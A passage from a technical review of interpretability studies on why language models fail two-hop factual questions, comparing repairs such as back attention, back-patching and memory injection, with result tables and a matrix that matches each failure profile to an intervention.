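Yu and colleagues' remedy, back attention, lets a lower layer read vectors from higher layers at other positions. For example, a lower layer at "spouse" or "is" could read the upper-layer vector at "mother", which favours "Maria". That would leave enough layers above to retrieve her attributes and apply the second relation. Back-patching, by contrast, copies a vector to a lower layer at the same position, and the experimenter has to choose the layers for each query.

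Yu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer from scratch with back attention, and it reached the accuracy of an ordinary two-layer transformer on arithmetic tasks. Adding back attention to existing language models improved accuracy on five reasoning datasets. They tested four models at first and report five models in the published version.

These gains show that access to later states can be useful, but they don't confirm the diagnosis. Reading the output of a higher layer gives the model something like extra depth, which could help with many tasks. Better evidence would be a gain concentrated in queries where the bridge entity had scored only slightly higher than the answer.

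### Weak recall and weak extraction

In their recall-and-extract account, Liu and colleagues attribute failures to the multi-hop question not prompting the model to recall enough of the relevant knowledge. When the model knew every fact but answered incorrectly, Patchscopes recovered entities from later hops less often than in correctly answered questions. The difference was especially clear in shallow layers at the last position.

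Liu and colleagues also found signs of a second problem. Even in deep layers at the last position, the correct answer often did not dominate the readings, and it sometimes appeared only about as often as the bridge entities. They attribute this to deep attention layers extracting the answer too weakly from what the model has recalled.

The deep-layer readings are weak evidence of what causes the failures. Patchscopes readings from these layers largely reflect what the model is about to output, so the correct answer will appear less often whenever the model is going to be wrong. Late resolution, a missing second fact and competition from the bridge entity would all produce this pattern. The shallow readings are more informative because they come before the output, but they could equally reflect differences in how easy the answers are to guess.

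On questions where the model also failed at least one of the single hops, entities from early hops were much harder to decode at the source position. This suggests that the readings can be used to distinguish a missing fact from a failure to combine known ones.

Liu and colleagues interpret back-patching differently from its inventors. They argue that copying a vector from a deep layer into a shallow one makes the model more likely to recall entities from later hops, which compensates for weak early recall. The success rates in the previous tables fit either interpretation. Tracking the bridge entity and the answer after a successful patch would help decide between them. If the patch restores the chain, removing Lennon from the copied vector should make the model fail again, but if the model recalls Ono directly, it might still answer correctly.

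### Supplying the bridge entity

An earlier repair simply inserts the missing name. In *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) suggested that models often fail because they do not recall the unnamed entity. One of their prompts is "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", and the entity to inject is the Great Barrier Reef. If $b$ is a list with a 1 for each token of that name and a 0 for every other token, they changed the attention output at one layer to

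$$a^{\ell} + \tau\,W_U^{\top}b,$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength. In this example, the probability of "Australia" rose by 189%.

The experiments tested injections at every layer of two GPT-2 models, with strengths from 1 to 15, on 106 handwritten pairs of prompts and 1,000 pairs generated from the 2WikiMultiHop dataset. The table gives the average change at the best layer and strength, beside the change from injecting common words instead.

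| Model and prompts | Answer probability, one hop | Answer probability, two hops | Change with bridge entity | Change with common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, handwritten | 0.157 | 0.087 | +45% | −7.6% to −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Small, generated | 0.0007 | 0.00086 | +424% | −17.1% to +1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large, handwritten | 0.28 | 0.157 | +68% | −9.8% to −4.4% |
| GPT-2 Large, generated | 0.0023 | 0.002 | +204% | +3.5% to +17.6% |

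The largest percentage increases, which occurred on the generated prompts, are the least relevant to two-hop failures. On these prompts, the models gave the answer almost no probability even when the prompt named the bridge entity, so they apparently did not know the second fact. Raising a probability of 0.00086 by 424% would give only about 0.0045. The handwritten prompts provide better evidence because the model did noticeably worse on them when it had to work out the bridge entity itself.

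The control with common words shows that the choice of word matters, but it somewhat favours the bridge entity, because Sakarvadia and colleagues had chosen the layer and strength to suit that entity. The control also does not show whether the model used the entity to look up a fact, since the words "Great Barrier Reef" may raise the score of "Australia" by association alone. Injecting a reef from another country would be a stricter control, because the answer should then change to that country.

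This method can't repair a question whose intermediate step is unknown, because someone has to supply the bridge entity. *Patchscopes* (2024), which introduced the reading method of the same name, describes a repair that needs less information. Jan and colleagues explain that the experimenter splits the question into its two hops by hand and patches the vector from one part into the other. The test set was small because Vicuna 13B represented both facts correctly in only 46 of 1,104 examples. Patching into layers 6 to 16 worked best, and the suggested reason is that by later layers the model has already processed the second relation and copied the result to the last position.

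### Matching the repair to the failure

The explanations are compatible, and different queries may fail for different reasons. An experimenter can compare each failed query with successful ones that have the same relations and type of bridge entity, then test the intervention that fits the failed query's layer profile. The intervention should work better on failures with that profile than on other failures. In the table, "on time" means at about the same layer as in the successful queries.

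| Explanation | Expected profile in failed queries | Intervention that should help |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not recall the bridge entity (Sakarvadia and colleagues) | The bridge entity is weak or undetectable at every layer | Inject the correct bridge entity before the second hop |
| The model identifies the bridge entity too late (Biran and colleagues) | The bridge entity appears late at t1, and the answer stays weak at t2 | Copy the late vector at t1 into an earlier layer |
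| The upper layers cannot apply the second fact (Zhang and colleagues) | The bridge entity appears on time, but the answer does not rise at t2 | Train the upper layers on the fact, or share weights between lower and upper layers |
| The bridge entity beats the answer (Yu and colleagues) | Both rise at t2 in the last layers, and the bridge entity finishes higher | Use back attention, or lower the bridge entity's score in the last layers |
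| Early recall is too weak (Liu and colleagues) | Entities from later hops are rarely decodable in shallow layers at t2 | Copy deeper vectors into shallow layers, or have the model write out the steps |
| Deep attention extracts too little (Liu and colleagues) | The answer is decodable in earlier layers but does not dominate the deep ones | Strengthen the deep attention updates that favour the answer |
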